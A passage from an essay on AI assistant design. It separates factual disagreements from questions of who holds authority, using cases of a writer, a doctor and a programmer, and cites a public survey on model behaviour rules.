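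This works only if the middle level knows better than the user. A firm where everyone builds queries by joining strings won't forbid it, and a firm that requires American English may do so only out of habit. OpenAI has looked for a broader source of authority by asking the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some rules where they didn't. Such a survey can help decide how much say a user should have, but not whether a query is safe.

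### Disagreements about facts and about authority

Many disputes between a user and an expert combine a question that evidence can answer with one that it can't:

| Case | Facts | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | Will her readers understand "prepone"? | Who decides how she should sound? |
| The doctor | Does the treatment work for patients like this one? | Who decides while the evidence is unclear, and what must the patient be told? |
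| The programmer | Can an attacker read the balances? | May she accept that risk for her customers? |

The programmer's dispute is almost entirely about facts. Once she has seen the SQL injection attack, she and the experts will probably want the same query, so nobody has to overrule anyone. If she still wants to take the risk, more evidence won't help, and the decision belongs to her employer and the customers it answers to.

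The writer's dispute is mostly about who gets to decide. If her readers are American and have never seen the word, the assistant can tell her, and she may still decide to use it.

The doctor's case is the hardest because the doctor and patient have to decide on treatment now, and the facts may not be known for years. The assistant can help by showing them the guideline and how strong its evidence is, and by not making their decision the default for the next patient.
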